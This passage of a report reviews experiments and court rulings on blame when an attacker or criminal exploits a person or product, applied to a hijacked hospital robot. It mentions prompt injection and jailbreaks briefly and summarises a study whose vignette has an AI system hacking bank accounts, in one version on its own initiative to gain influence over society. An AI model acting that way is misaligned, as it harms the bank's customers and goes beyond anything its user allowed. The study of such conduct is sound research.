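People's judgments of the businessman did not reliably depend on whether a person or a non-human cause set events off, whether the tourist dropped the nut by accident or on purpose, or whether the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump. The businessman's rating fell only when the tourist intended more of what followed or took over his mind. The table gives average responsibility ratings for the versions in which the second person, like the businessman, meant to kill.

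| Change in the first party's part | Rating of the manipulated person | Rating of the first party |
|---|---|---|
| Intends the other person's action instead of merely foreseeing it, with no thought of a death | 5.83 → 5.47 | 3.86 → 4.95 |
| Intends the death as well as the action | 5.44 → 4.87 | 5.13 → 6.11 |
| Uses mind control instead of changing the surroundings | 5.42 → 3.63 | 5.90 → 6.50 |
| Is a person using mind control instead of a non-human cause | 5.74 → 3.52 | 2.60 → 6.33 |

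People were evidently not dividing a fixed amount of blame, because the amounts lost and gained did not match. When the first party intended the other person's action, that party gained about three times as much blame as the manipulated person lost. Under mind control, the manipulated person lost 1.79 points, about 1.2 standard deviations, while the manipulator gained only 0.60, partly because the manipulator's rating was already close to the top of the scale.

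Murray and Lombrozo call the mind-control effect "bypassing", because the manipulator gets around the other person's normal reasoning and desires. It was the only kind of manipulation that pushed the average rating of a deliberate killer below the midpoint. Of the three ratings, free will fell the most, from 5.23 to 2.78. Blame fell from 5.30 to 3.61, and having caused the death fell from 5.66 to 4.57. People who read about a drugged killer mostly excused him but still tended to agree that he had caused the death.

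The same data raise a difficulty for Phillips and Shaw's account. People also gave the manipulator lower ratings when the manipulated person intended the death. Control cannot explain this, because the manipulated person acted later and could not have influenced the manipulator. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that when two people want the same outcome, it depends less on either of them. A determined killer will find another way if the first plan fails, so the death would probably have happened even if the other person had behaved differently. The manipulator reduced the manipulated person's rating significantly more than the manipulated person reduced the manipulator's only in cases of bypassing.

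This matters for the robot because attackers can make a machine cause harm in different ways. The intruder who logs in and drives the robot at a patient is doing something close to bypassing. Someone who sticks a misleading sign on the corridor wall changes only the surroundings, and the robot responds as it normally would. A prompt injection is harder to classify because the AI system reads it as input, but it may work like a direct command. If people judge machines as they judge manipulated people, they should excuse the robot more readily when an intruder takes control of it than when someone deceives it.

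Some results suggest that people may not judge machines this way. Mind control made no significant difference when the manipulated person foresaw the death but did not intend it. When the second party was an animal, an object or a robot that caused the death unintentionally, manipulation reduced its rating from 2.61 to 2.06, about a quarter of the reduction for a person who meant to kill. Those ratings had little room to fall because they were already near the bottom of the scale. Still, much of the leniency towards the drugged businessman may come from the thought that his murderous desire was not really his own, and a delivery robot has no such desire.

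These stories also have no one in the position of the robot's maker. In the Manhattan story, the closest equivalent would be someone who could have checked the coffee for drugs but chose to save the money. Neither set of manipulation experiments measured how much people would blame such a person. A reader who excuses the businessman could still blame a café that had ignored a warning about its coffee.

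### When the attacker intended a different harm

Adversary-induced harm isn't always intended. An intruder might take over the hospital robot to steal medicines, or as a prank, and accidentally break a patient's hip. The harm would still be adversary-induced because the intruder deliberately misused the robot.

Phillips and Shaw tested a version of this with 334 people. The government again caused a food shortage to provoke an attack, this time on the village of Shaki. The workers attacked either Shaki, as planned, or Nobi, a village on the other side of the country, to the government's dismay. Participants blamed the workers slightly more when they attacked Nobi, with an average of 4.27 against 3.89. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, much smaller than in the first study. Blame on the government hardly changed, at 6.01 and 6.05.

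The two versions also differed in whether the government knew what the workers would do, so the result may reflect foresight as well as intention. Even so, the workers' rating changed while the government's did not, which counts against the idea that leniency towards the workers must come from greater blame for the government.

Intending to cause another person's action can reduce that person's blame, even without an intention to cause the death. In one of Murray and Lombrozo's versions, the tourist drops the nut to fluster the businessman and neither intends nor foresees that Cedric will die. People rated the businessman less responsible than when the tourist had only foreseen the jump, but the reduction was small, 0.36 points when the businessman meant to kill. The reduction was larger when the tourist wanted Cedric dead, but it then appeared only if the businessman also wanted him dead.

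Cheung and colleagues studied how much people blame the person who set events in motion. They gave 136 people versions of the murder story in which Adam told Ben either to kill or only to "rough up" Veronica, and Ben killed her either deliberately or by accident. When Adam had asked only for a beating, his blame rating averaged 85.2, compared with 94.0 for Ben. When he had asked for a killing, the two men's ratings were almost identical, at about 92. Whether Ben meant to kill her made no detectable difference to how people compared the two men.

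Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the effect should have been larger in the version where Adam asked for a beating and Ben freely decided on murder. The death was then Ben's own choice, so Adam should have lost much of the responsibility for it. A high rating for Adam is still understandable, because he had arranged a violent crime.

Together, these results suggest that a robot's maker would be blamed more when an intruder's prank went wrong than when the intruder set out to injure a patient. The difference would probably be modest, because in both cases the intruder takes direct control of the robot, which is what reduced responsibility most in the manipulation experiments.

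### How bad the harm seems

Intent may also affect how much damage people think was done. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013) described a chief executive whose bad investment reduced his employees' pay. Some participants learned that he had done it on purpose to make the employees work harder, and others learned that it was a mistake. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants judged the harm to be greater when he had intended it.

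Ames and Fiske found the same inflation when they asked for estimates in money, and it persisted when they offered participants a reward for accuracy. They proposed that people who want to blame someone see more damage to blame that person for. They had inferred this motive from what people said, so in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015) they measured it more directly, by letting participants choose between condemning the person who had caused the harm and doing other appealing tasks. Participants chose condemnation more often when the harm was intentional.

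This supports Alicke's prediction that people will see an intrusion as worse than an equally harmful accident. It could also increase what a maker pays. If jurors valued the patient's $100,000 loss at $120,000 because they were angry that an intruder caused it deliberately, a maker with 35% of the fault would owe $42,000 under several liability instead of $35,000. That is still much less than the $70,000 it would owe for the misread corridor.

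*Betrayal aversion* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2003) reports five studies comparing crimes by people with a duty to protect the victim with identical crimes by people without that duty. The studies made the same comparison for harm from safety products. Participants assigned more punishment and felt stronger negative emotions when the harm involved a betrayal.

The researchers also asked people to choose between two airbags. One left drivers with a 2% risk of death in a serious crash. The other reduced that risk to 1% but added a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. Most people preferred the first, although it was nearly twice as dangerous. Their preference reversed when the extra 0.01% risk came from a source that involved no betrayal. The results were similar for smoke alarms and vaccines.

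For the hospital robot, the two effects conflict. Neither pair of researchers compared an attack on a product with the product's own failure, so we cannot tell from their results which effect is stronger.

### From story characters to manufacturers

These experiments measured what people say about strangers in stories, when their answers had no consequences for anyone. Jurors, by contrast, hear evidence for days, argue with one another and know that their verdict will affect a real person. The stories also state plainly what everyone intended, which people seldom know after a real accident.

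In Murray and Lombrozo's experiments, ratings of the manipulated person also varied across the six stories, although the main effects generally ran in the same direction. Cheung and colleagues used only stories that ended in a death, and many of their ratings were so high that there was little room for differences to appear. Stories with a less severe harm, such as a broken hip, might make it easier for people to distinguish between the parties.

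Phillips and Shaw recruited their participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, as did Murray and Lombrozo. Cheung and colleagues used a similar British service. Online volunteers are not a cross-section of the public, and many read carelessly. In one experiment, Murray and Lombrozo excluded 202 people, leaving 480, mostly for failing a simple question about the story or for apparently taking part twice. Phillips and Shaw excluded nobody and still found that manipulation reduced blame, so the exclusions probably did not produce the basic result.

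A more serious problem is that the earlier party in most of these stories did something, such as giving an overdose, ordering an attack or dropping a pill, while the maker's fault in the hospital example is an omission. Cheung and colleagues list negligence by omission as a topic for future study. People might give a careless omission even less weight than the enabling acts in *Causes, Enablers and the Law*, or they might judge it more harshly because preventing intrusions is part of a manufacturer's job.

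The people in the stories are also individuals, whereas a manufacturer makes its decisions through many employees, sells thousands of copies of the same robot and profits from each one. It can also pay for a test that no bystander could be expected to run. In *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people give more weight to signs that a harm was unintentional when a relative caused it than when a stranger did. People may therefore be less willing to excuse a company for meaning well than to excuse a person they know. That would make them harsher on the manufacturer in both hospital cases, because it intended neither injury.

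## Experiments and polls on machines, hackers and blame

Unlike the stories about manipulated people, experiments on self-driving cars and AI agents often include a manufacturer, and some ask participants to rate the company directly. Most compare a machine with a human who makes the same mistake, which shows how people react to an autonomous failure. Fewer involve a hacker. One experiment comes closest to comparing a misused system with one that fails unprompted, but it varies both the cause of the failure and the maker's mistake.

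### When the machine fails by itself

Liu and Du (2021) told participants about a semi-autonomous car crash for which either the automation or the human driver was solely responsible. Participants blamed the automation more than the driver and found its conduct less acceptable. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, suggest that the wording may have produced the difference. The story attributed the automation's error to a "malfunction" and the driver's to "inattentiveness", which readers may not regard as equal faults.

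In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed 206 adults in the UK six traffic incidents in pictures and text. Half the participants read that an "advanced autonomous computer system with an impeccable safety record" was driving, and the other half read about the same incidents with an experienced human driver. Each incident came in three versions: a near miss, a collision without injuries and a collision with injuries. The stories left some doubt about whether the vehicle or a third party had caused the incident. In five of the six incidents, participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver and trusted it less.

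In the sixth, which involved a bus, they blamed the human driver far more. The researchers suspected that people thought a human could foresee this accident more easily than a machine could. They ran a second experiment that varied how strongly the scene hinted at the danger, and found that the reversal depended on how far a human driver could have foreseen the accident. They concluded that people blame machines and humans for falling short of what they think each is good at, rather than simply holding machines to a higher standard.

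This is another reason people might blame a maker less after an intrusion. Patients probably expect a hospital robot to notice someone standing in a corridor, but they may not expect it to tell a forged command from a genuine one. If so, the navigation error would disappoint them more than the intrusion, even if they didn't care about the intruder's free choice.

Zhang and colleagues cite two other experiments that complicate these results. In Hong (2020), a car hit a jaywalking pedestrian, and participants blamed an AI driver more than a human one. Franklin and colleagues (2021) made the driving situation harder and found that blame fell by the same amount for humans and machines. That result fits poorly with the idea that people adjust blame to what each kind of driver does well, although driving can be harder in many ways.

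In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that participants blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision, this time in agriculture. The study varied whether the decision-maker knew about the danger and whether any harm followed. The robot received less blame than the human in three of the four combinations, and in the fourth the difference was too small to rule out chance. People usually receive more blame when the outcome is worse, but participants blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it didn't. This difference was statistically clear only when the robot had known about the danger.

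The label given to a machine also affects how much people blame it. *Hazardous machinery*, by Dawtry and Callan, reports three experiments on whether people treat a robot involved in an accident as an agent, something that acts for itself. Participants saw more agency in machines described as "autonomous robots" than in those described as "machines", and blamed them more as a result. A news report that calls the hospital device a robot could therefore lead readers to blame it more than if the report called it a trolley.

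People who blame a robot may also blame the company behind it. In research on self-driving cars, including work by Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021), people also blame parties who were not at the accident but had a duty to make the car safe, such as its manufacturer.

### When a human being is also at fault

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used stories about cars with two drivers, a main driver and a second one who could override the first. Either could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both made mistakes.

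The researchers combined ratings of blame with ratings of causal responsibility, because the two did not differ significantly. They also averaged the ratings of the car and the car company. This makes the results relevant to makers but hides any difference between how people judged the company and how they judged the car.

When only one driver erred, people rated humans and machines about the same. In the first study, the averages work out to about 82 for a machine at fault and 86 for a human at fault, a gap that chance could explain. When both drivers erred, people rated the machine less harshly if its partner was human. A machine that drove at the pedestrian averaged 68.0 when the second driver was a machine that did nothing, but 57.2 when the second driver was a human who did nothing.

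The second study compared shared control with a fully autonomous car, which averaged 75.6 after failing to avoid the pedestrian. The average was 59.5 when the machine was the main driver and a human failed to correct it, and 48.5 when a human was the main driver and the machine failed to step in. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so opinions about competence did not explain the leniency. The effect did not appear in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

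Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern after a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, in which neither the car's Autopilot system nor its driver braked for a truck. The press focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it.

These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues gave each vehicle one driver, so participants who thought the vehicle was at fault had nobody else in it to blame. Awad and colleagues sometimes added a careless human, who drew blame away from the machine. People can expect a lot of a machine that drives alone and still excuse part of its failure when a human should have caught the mistake. However, Liu and Du found more blame for automation that was solely at fault, and Awad and colleagues did not. The word "malfunction" may explain this remaining disagreement.

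The drop of 16 to 27 points in the second study suggests that a car company might benefit from an attacker's presence, since an attacker is also a human wrongdoer. The comparison is loose because the human in these stories was a driver with a duty to prevent the crash, and nobody intended to kill the pedestrian.

### A user's criminal order and an AI system's own decision

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) addresses the question more directly. Participants read about an AI system that hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. The researchers varied how much of the plan came from a user, Henry Brown. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100 and, separately, its causal role and how far it could have foreseen the losses.

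| Who chose the hack | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders it to break into the bank | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money quickly, and the AI system chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI system decides by itself to seek money and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 |

About 54 people read each version. They shifted blame to the AI system once it chose the criminal method, and blamed it to the same degree when it also came up with the goal. In that last version, Henry only talked about his political ambitions, and the system sought money to increase its own influence on society. People apparently cared about who decided to commit the crime and gave little weight to how independently the system reasoned.

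The researchers then swapped the roles, so that a rogue AI system ordered Henry to break into the bank and he obeyed. His blame averaged 87, the same as when he had given the order, whereas the AI system had received only 47 for obeying him. People therefore excused the machine for following orders far more than they excused Henry, perhaps because they thought he could have refused. The machine's blame fell by more than 25 points when it was following orders, although the experiments on manipulated people had suggested that being under someone else's control might do little to reduce a robot's blame.

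The fourth study added the developer, who corresponds to the maker of the hospital robot. In one version, a malicious user ordered the hack. The developer had learned in testing that the system could identify banks' infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but released it to get ahead of competitors. In the other version, the user asked only for money and the AI system chose to hack. This developer had not run adequate security evaluations, which experts said could have anticipated the failure. Henry also left the system unsupervised while he went shopping.

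| Average rating | User orders the hack (81 people) | AI system chooses the hack (78 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Blame on the developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Developer's causal role | 77.9 | 81.8 |
| How far the developer could foresee the losses | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Blame on the user | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| Blame on the AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |

The developer received 4.5 points less blame when a malicious user gave the order, but that gap could easily be chance. The spread of the ratings is compatible with anything from about 13 points less blame to 4 points more. The study therefore rules out a very large reduction in the developer's blame, but not a moderate one.

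Hart and Honoré's principle about deliberate acts predicts these results poorly. Henry freely and knowingly chose to rob a bank, so the principle implies that the developer's role was a mere condition, not a cause. But participants gave the developer a causal rating of 78, not far below Henry's 86. However, they rated each party on a separate scale, and might have named Henry if asked to pick one cause.

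Foreseeability alone does not explain the result either. Participants thought the developer was much better able to foresee the losses when the user ordered the hack, presumably because its own tests had shown the danger. That should have led them to blame it more than the developer that had skipped its evaluations. The malicious user's involvement may have reduced the developer's blame by about as much as its knowledge increased it. Or participants may have considered ignoring a test as bad as not running one, and disregarded the user when judging the developer. The two versions differ in both the developer's testing and the user's role, so comparing them cannot establish which explanation is right.

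The results also give little support to Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap, since participants put plenty of blame on the developer when the AI system had made the decision. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against such a gap, but the developer in their study had plainly neglected a duty. A fair test would need a developer who had run every reasonable check.

Separate ratings can hide a large difference in what a developer would pay. If a jury divided fault in proportion to these ratings and left out the AI system, which cannot pay, the developer would bear 69% of the fault when the AI system chose the hack, but only 47% when the user ordered it. Under the rule that a defendant owes the whole loss only if it has at least 51% of the fault, the developer would pay everything in the first case and less than half in the second. Nearly all of the drop in the developer's share comes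 from participants judging Henry much more harshly in the second case. Real jurors may not divide fault this way.

When Henry, the user, had asked only for money, adding the developer to the story lowered his blame from 50 to 36 but did not significantly change the AI system's. Participants also rated how likely the hack would have been without Henry. For the malicious Henry, the average rose from about 24 to 59 once participants knew of the developer's lapse. They may have reasoned that if a company sells a dangerous system to the public, somebody else will misuse it. A jury that reasoned this way would be unlikely to accept a maker's defense that the criminal chose freely.

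These findings all come from online volunteers in the UK and the US judging the theft of money from a bank. Henry had ordinary access to the system and told it what to do. He did not defeat a safeguard, as in a jailbreak, or break in, as the hospital intruder did. People might judge a developer less harshly if a clever attacker had overcome its defences.

### What happens to trust after a hack

Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, asked people to judge a company whose self-driving car had been attacked. In their first experiment, 163 people in the UK watched an animated journey from inside "Vehicle X". The car dealt safely with four situations involving a bus. During the fifth, the dashboard went wrong and a warning sounded. The researchers then explained that this was a cyberattack. Nobody in the story was hurt.

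Beforehand, participants saw a review that rated the car's readiness to deal with attacks at 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of five. Afterwards, they read either four favourable or four unfavourable statements about the company's response. Trust in the car fell from 80 out of 100 before the journey to 34 at the end, and trust in the company fell from 70 to 33.

Participants also rated how much they agreed that the company was "most to blame" for the attack. Average agreement ranged from 52 to 77 across the six groups, so even a well-prepared company that responded well scored slightly above the midpoint. It is unclear whom participants were comparing the company with. Some may have blamed it more than the attackers, while others may have left out the attackers, who were unknown, and considered only the parties who were supposed to keep the car safe.

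The company's conduct after the attack had a clearer effect than its preparations. Agreement was 12 to 17 points higher when the response was poor, whatever the star rating. Participants blamed the company with the lowest security rating about nine points more than the one with the highest, but the differences between ratings could be due to chance. Participants tended to agree that the company could have prepared better, even when it had 4.8 stars.

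Preparation may have had a weak effect because participants were unfamiliar with cybersecurity. When they rated ten features of a self-driving car, they put "cyber" last, and some wrote that they had not understood the term until the attack happened. The researchers therefore added definitions and repeated the experiment with 155 people in the UK and 155 in Japan. Security rose to fifth place in both countries. After a poor response, agreement that the company was most to blame averaged 71 in the UK and 58 in Japan. After a good response, it averaged 57 in the UK and 49 in Japan. When the company had the lowest security rating, British participants blamed it more than Japanese participants did.

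These experiments show that people still blame a company that was hacked. They cannot show whether people blame it less than a company whose software simply failed, because every participant learned of an attack. The researchers could test this with the same animation by telling half the participants that a software fault had disrupted the dashboard.

Some driving-simulator studies include both an attack and a fault, but they measure trust instead of blame. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* reports on 38 people who experienced two failures while riding in a partly automated car. In one, the turn signals did not appear on the display. In the other, the screen showed ransomware, software that locks a system until someone pays. Trust fell after the failures, especially after the ransomware.

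These results don't show that people react worse to attacks than to faults, because a ransom demand on the screen is easier to notice than a missing indicator light. The researchers call the two failures "explicit" and "silent". A fairer comparison would use an equally alarming fault, such as a screen that goes black and shows an error message. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell used the same pair of failures, also with 38 participants, and found that an objective measure of trust fell afterwards. *How system failures and ransomwares affect drivers' trust and attitudes* describes a study of 37 drivers that also varied whether the failure came early or late in the journey.

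Other simulator research compares attacks with normal driving. *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* describes a simulated driverless taxi in which people took an ordinary ride and then experienced a passive and an active attack. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lim and colleagues (2024), in which trust dropped sharply after a cyberattack and recovered only partly once the system worked without errors again.

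Losing trust in a car is different from blaming its maker. A passenger might refuse to get back into a hacked car because the attackers have not been caught, even though she believes the company did everything it could. She might also blame the maker for a fault but keep using the car if she thought the maker had fixed it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A stricter experiment would vary the cause of the accident but keep the maker's conduct the same. Researchers could use the robot whose brakes fail on a double command, which a nurse triggers by accident in one version and an intruder triggers deliberately in another. They would add a third version in which two automatic messages trigger the fault. In all three, the maker would have skipped the same test, and the odds of an accident would be the same.

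The extra version would show whether any human involvement is enough to reduce blame on the maker, as the results of Awad and colleagues suggest it might. If so, participants would blame the maker as little after the nurse's mistake as after the attack, and more when no other person was involved.

Participants should give separate ratings and percentages, and say how much of the patient's loss the maker should pay. Another version in which the maker did run the test would show how much blame a company gets just for building the robot.

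The experiment would also need to be large. With 80 people per version, roughly the number in Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, or about 12 points on that study's blame scale. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 400 people per version.

### What people say they fear

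Polls reach a broader public than these experiments, but they tend to measure concern about danger instead of judgments of fault. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on 30 September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have increased the 33% figure.

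Because the question made people choose, the 33% does not measure how many Americans worry about autonomous systems. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The 52% also doesn't show that people would excuse a company whose system a criminal had misused. The question wasn't worded to include the system's maker, and people can fear an event because it seems likely or catastrophic without having decided whose fault it would be. Someone might worry most about misuse because she thinks AI companies do too little to prevent it.

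Other answers suggest that many people hold such a view. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Even if the 14% who did not support the standards were all among the 52% who worried more about misuse, almost three-quarters of that group still supported them. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Neither question distinguished safeguards against attackers from safeguards against a system's own errors, so the poll cannot show which kind people most want companies to provide.

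Surveys about hacked vehicles have a similar limit. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues describe one by Khan and colleagues (2023), who asked 2,062 people in Australia, New Zealand, the US and the UK about six possible obstacles to self-driving cars, including data privacy, cybersecurity regulation and insurance against attacks. People who knew more about self-driving cars and cybersecurity considered these obstacles more important, while people with more education considered them less important. The survey measured what might discourage people from using the technology. To learn whom they would blame, a pollster would have to describe a particular accident, say what the maker had done to prevent it, and give half the respondents a version involving a hacker.

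## Court rulings when a criminal exploits a product or place

Juries decide fewer of these cases than the experiments might suggest, because when a criminal has exploited a product, an American judge can end the lawsuit before trial by ruling that the maker had no duty to prevent the crime or that the crime was a superseding cause. Judges have done this for a drug company and for fertiliser manufacturers, but have refused to do it for airlines, an aircraft maker and a medical centre whose computers were hacked. The ruling depends in large part on whether the defendant's job already included keeping criminals out.

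### How a court handles an intervening crime

Suppose the patient hit by the hijacked robot sues its maker for negligence. The judge first decides whether the maker owed her a duty to guard against this kind of harm. If the maker owed no such duty, she loses, however careless it was. American courts start from the rule that nobody has to protect another person from a stranger's deliberate crime. Woodbury, Gramling and Northrip (2011), lawyers who defend drug and device companies, quote Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that everyone has a right to rely on other people to act lawfully.

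Judge Goettel, in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), took the two most common exceptions to the rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). A duty can arise if the defendant's own act exposed someone to a high risk of harm, or if the two had a special relationship, such as that between a hotel and its guest or an employer and its employee. The patient could argue that selling a robot that strangers can command creates a high risk.

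A judge may consider whether a crime was foreseeable in deciding whether there was a duty, and the jury usually considers it again in deciding whether the crime was a superseding cause. In New York, a crime ordinarily ends the earlier party's liability unless that party should reasonably have foreseen it. *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), a ruling by Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal trial court in Manhattan, gives the example of a police officer who shot his wife. She sued the city for failing to identify officers who were unfit to carry guns. The shooting did not excuse the city, because the city should have foreseen it. A judge can decide the question of superseding cause without the jury only when no reasonable jury could find the crime foreseeable.

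If the claim survives, the jury decides whether the maker was careless and, in many states, divides the fault between the maker and others.

The Second Restatement has two rules for crimes that somebody's carelessness made possible. One treats the crime as a superseding cause unless the careless party realised, or should have realised, that their conduct was likely to create such an opportunity and that someone might take it. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (2017) quoted this rule in a case about hacked employee records. Under the other rule, a crime does not excuse a party whose conduct was careless because it made that crime possible. FindLaw, a legal website, gives the example of a building owner, who must fit secure locks to protect the tenants even though only a criminal would take advantage of a bad lock.

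The Third Restatement reduces most of this to whether the harm resulted from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. The maker that skipped the robot's security test therefore remains liable for the intrusion. It might not be liable if it had run the security test but skipped testing the sensors in crowds. A better sensor might have stopped the robot before it reached the patient, but the maker could argue that the crowd test was meant to prevent accidents, not assaults. Neither Restatement binds a court that has not adopted it.

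### When a product fails alone

If the robot misreads the corridor, the patient must still prove a defect or carelessness, but she does not have to overcome the rule about strangers' crimes. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), expect courts to hold makers responsible for most crashes that a self-driving vehicle itself causes, and think courts should. Makers can still argue that nobody has proved a defect, that the accident was unforeseeable or that someone else was responsible.

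Marchant and Bazzi's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's laser sensors reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, in time to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking. The human operator was watching a television programme. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's relatives. In another case, a motorcyclist hit a self-driving General Motors car. Police put the fault entirely on him, but the company still settled his claim. Marchant and Bazzi suggest that it may have feared bad publicity or a hostile jury. Their analysis does not cover hacked vehicles.

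Recent claims over AI models have also begun with failures that involved no attacker. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot that a teenage boy had used before killing himself.

In a Nebraska case, a tyre failed on a Ford vehicle and left its driver stranded, and a man then murdered her. Her family sued Ford and the tyre maker, Firestone. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana (2003), the state's Supreme Court accepted that the alleged facts, if proved, would show that both companies had breached their duty not to sell defective products. It still upheld the dismissal of the case, because that duty did not generally require a manufacturer to guard against strangers' crimes. The trial court had said that knowing there are bad people in the world was not enough to make the murder foreseeable.

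If the same failure had sent the car into a ditch and injured the driver, the companies could not have used this defence. But the ruling does not show that courts favour makers whenever a criminal is involved. The duty to sell sound tyres is meant to prevent crashes, not murders, so even the Third Restatement's test would probably have favoured Ford and Firestone. The murderer also did not exploit the tyre the way an intruder exploits an unpatched robot.

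### Poisoned capsules and fertiliser bombs

In February 1986, Diane Elsroth took two Tylenol capsules for a headache and died of cyanide poisoning. Someone had apparently bought or stolen the package, replaced some of the medicine with cyanide, resealed the package and put it on a supermarket shelf in Bronxville, New York. The killer was never identified. Elsroth's estate sued the supermarket and McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made Tylenol.

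McNeil knew this could happen. In 1982, someone had killed people in the Chicago area by the same method, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had responded by requiring tamper-resistant packaging. McNeil glued the box shut and put a shrink seal around the cap and a foil seal over the mouth of the bottle. The estate said that McNeil should have used better packaging and sold only solid caplets, which are harder to poison.

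Goettel rejected the claim about capsules because he held that drug makers have no duty to design products that thwart criminal tampering. He compared capsules to small handguns, whose makers had repeatedly defeated similar claims even though criminal use of handguns is far more foreseeable. He also held that, even if McNeil had such a duty, selling capsules in this packaging was not unreasonably dangerous. The FDA had concluded that tamper-proof packaging was impossible, and anyone skilled enough to reseal the box could have poisoned caplets too. The claim about packaging failed partly because the estate had offered no evidence that McNeil could feasibly have used a better design.

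Only the ruling on duty treats an attack differently from an accident. The ruling on design doesn't show a difference, because a maker whose product failed without an attacker could also win by showing that nobody knew how to make it safer. The judge evidently cared about the criminal's role as well. He objected that the estate wanted the companies to pay for a murder because nobody could make the murderer pay.

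The fertiliser cases are better evidence of a real difference, because the claimants said that prevention was cheap. In 1995, Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols used ammonium nitrate fertiliser in the bomb that destroyed the Murrah Building in Oklahoma City. Victims sued ICI, the alleged manufacturer, claiming that it had sold an explosive grade of the chemical as fertiliser and that known additives would have prevented the disaster. They also cited a speaker's warning at an industry symposium in the early 1970s that someone could drive a 20-ton lorry load of ammonium nitrate into a town.

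In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), Judge Russell applied Oklahoma's three-part test for a superseding cause. The later act must be independent of the original one, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. He found the bombing independent because selling fertiliser does not lead people to plan bombings. He also found it sufficient, even though the fertiliser may have made the crime easier, so only foreseeability remained to be decided.

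Russell accepted that, on the facts alleged, ICI could have foreseen that terrorists might someday use ammonium nitrate in a bomb, but he thought this possibility too general. A Kansas farm cooperative that typically sold to farmers had sold the fertiliser, and nothing about the sale suggested a bomb. The appeals court agreed in 1998 that the bombers' crime was the superseding cause.

The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center led to a similar case. The bomb killed six people, and the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued the companies that had allegedly made the bomb's ingredients. The Port Authority pointed to a process patented in 1968 that made ammonium nitrate fertiliser non-detonable by adding 5% to 10% of another fertiliser, at little extra cost. The patent had entered the public domain in 1985. The appeals court had to assume the Port Authority's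 allegations were true, because the trial judge had dismissed the suit before anyone presented evidence.

Judge Roth (1999), writing for the court in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, still ruled for the companies, holding that they had no duty to prevent the bombing and that the terrorists' acts had broken the chain of causation. The fertilisers were raw materials that became explosive only when the terrorists mixed them with other chemicals. The companies had no control over the fertilisers after the sale, and bomb-making had nothing to do with their intended use.

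New Jersey law holds makers liable for some misuse and alteration of their products, if the industry could reasonably have anticipated it. The Port Authority cited an ammonium nitrate explosion that had killed 468 people in Texas, an anti-war bombing at the University of Wisconsin, safety rules in several European countries and a 1992 ban in Peru. The court decided that, even with this history, an attack like the one in New York was no more than a remote possibility. It added that the companies' knowledge of earlier bombings showed only what they themselves foresaw. This reasoning is weak, because past bombings and the foreign laws written in response to them are good evidence of what a reasonable company should have expected.

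Hart and Honoré's principle fits these results better than foreseeability does, because both courts treated the terrorists' intent as central. But the fertiliser worked safely on farms, whereas the unpatched robot already has its flaw when it leaves the factory, and an intruder can exploit that flaw without turning the robot into something else.

### Where a crime did not end the case

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, people injured on the ground and relatives of the dead sued the airlines and airport security companies for letting the hijackers board. The companies' lawyer drew almost the same distinction as the one between the two hospital cases. He conceded that an airline owes a duty to people on the ground when careless maintenance makes a plane crash into their houses, but denied any such duty here because of the "intentional intervening acts of the third party terrorists".

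Hellerstein rejected the distinction. New York courts had long allowed people on the ground to sue over badly operated planes, and he saw "no principled distinction between the modes of negligence" when the carelessness was in screening passengers. He reasoned that the airlines and security companies were in the best position to stop hijackers. He also noted that the number of victims was large but not unlimited, and that Congress had capped the defendants' liability at the limits of their insurance.

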